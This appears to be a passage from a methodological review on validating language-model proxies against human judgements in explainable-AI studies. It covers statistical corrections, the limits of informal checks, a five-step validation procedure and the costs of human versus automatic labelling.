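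When there are several averages to estimate, the human judgements need not be divided evenly among them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) assigns more of them to the tasks where the proxy turns out to be least reliable. This matched the precision of an even division with up to 22.7% fewer human judgements in synthetic data, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey of 68 tasks.

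### When an informal check is enough

*This human study* contrasts statistical corrections like these with informal checks, in which researchers find that simulated and human results are similar in one setting and take this as a reason to trust the simulation in a related one. They may compare the direction or size of effects, or ask whether readers can tell simulated answers from real ones. Anyone who uses the rank correlations that Kenny and colleagues report to justify ranking new explanation methods is relying on an informal check.

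Such a check cannot rule out a systematic error in the new setting. Suppose people accept 70% of predictions with either LIME or SHAP, while a proxy accepts 73% with LIME and 67% with SHAP. The proxy's average error is zero, but it gives LIME a false six-point advantage. High accuracy on single cases does not prevent systematic error either. In one simulation that the paper cites, automatic labels were 90% accurate, but using them in a regression produced a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

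The paper sets out two conditions for using simulated answers without correction. The cases of interest must not appear in the language model's training data, and the model's errors must not change the averages on which the conclusion depends. Researchers can sometimes establish the first condition, for example by using cases written after the training data ends, but they can rarely establish the second without collecting the human data that the simulated answers were meant to replace.

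An informal check is therefore enough for deciding what to test on people, but not for supporting a claim such as "people accept more predictions with LIME than with SHAP". Supporting that claim requires either human data alone or a corrected estimate, which is valid only if the human sample represents the cases of interest and was not used to train the proxy. According to the paper, by the time a researcher has enough human judgements to estimate the proxy's bias well, they may already be able to answer the question from those judgements alone.

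### How to validate a proxy

Before using a proxy in any of these ways, a researcher should compare it with human judgements on the task at hand. A sound comparison has five steps.

1. Fix the target: correctness, the model's output or a person's verdict. The researcher also writes the exact question that people will answer and decides which people to ask.

2. Measure how well people agree with each other. At least two people judge each prediction independently, because noise in their judgements limits how well any proxy can do. Asking the same person twice is also useful. One project described in *This human study* simulated 1,000 people from long interviews and scored each simulation against that person's ability to repeat their own survey answers two weeks later. The simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

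3. Compare the proxy with people item by item on fresh data. Nobody should have used these predictions to train the proxy, set its threshold or choose its prompt. With 200 predictions and 85% agreement, the margin of error is about 5 points. The researcher should also report κ, which corrects for chance agreement. In the worked example, κ is 0.61 with 15% disagreement but only 0.23 with 30%. If a language model may have seen some of the cases in training, the researcher can define the full set of cases of interest and compare the proxy with people on a random sample of it. The result then holds for that set, but not for cases outside it.

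4. Include enough cases where the model and common sense diverge, such as wrong answers that look plausible or right answers that rest on an irrelevant cue. Suppose these make up 10% of predictions, and the proxy agrees with people on 40% of them and on 98% of the rest. Overall agreement is 92%, which hides the failure. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 of the unusual cases. It is better to judge 100 of each kind, report them separately, and weight them by 0.1 and 0.9 to get the overall figure.

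5. Repeat the comparison after any change of domain or model. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applied them to answers from another, and still met their goal in more than 90% of runs. But the kind of question had not changed. Ye and Durrett's calibrator did worse than the model's own confidence when they moved it from misleading passages to ordinary trivia. Providers may also update a commercial language model without changing its name, so a proxy built on one needs occasional rechecking even if nothing else has changed.

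### What the combinations cost

Online workers in the studies of explanations earned roughly 3 to 8 cents per answer, so correcting an average saves very little money. With 15% disagreement, the tuned correction saves 125 human judgements, worth about $4 to $10. It takes 10,200 automatic judgements, so it saves money only if each costs less than about 0.04 to 0.1 cents.

Using 1,000 automatic judgements instead of 10,000 would give most of the benefit. The 200 human judgements would still be worth about 298, and each automatic judgement could cost up to 0.25 to 0.7 cents. The correction makes more sense when the automatic judgements already exist, or when the people are doctors or fraud analysts whose time costs far more than a few cents per answer.

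Routing can save more, because it replaces human verdicts on individual cases. At the 85% goal, it would spare people about 5,800 of 10,000 judgements after allowing for calibration, saving about $175 to $485. With five simulated annotators, the language models cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, they cost 0.66 times as much, and the share of pairs the system judged fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. With a goal of 80% agreement, a version with one simulated annotator judged 77.6% of the pairs for about a fifth of GPT-4's cost.

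The SimEvals studies paid workers $50 per condition, so screening out five of eight methods would save about $250 at that rate. Screening would save more in studies that look for smaller differences, because they need more workers, but it is also less reliable when differences are small.

At the same rates, having two people judge each of 200 predictions would cost between $12 and $33, excluding recruitment and study design. For tasks that laypeople can do, the price of human judgements is therefore rarely a good reason to use a proxy that nobody has validated.
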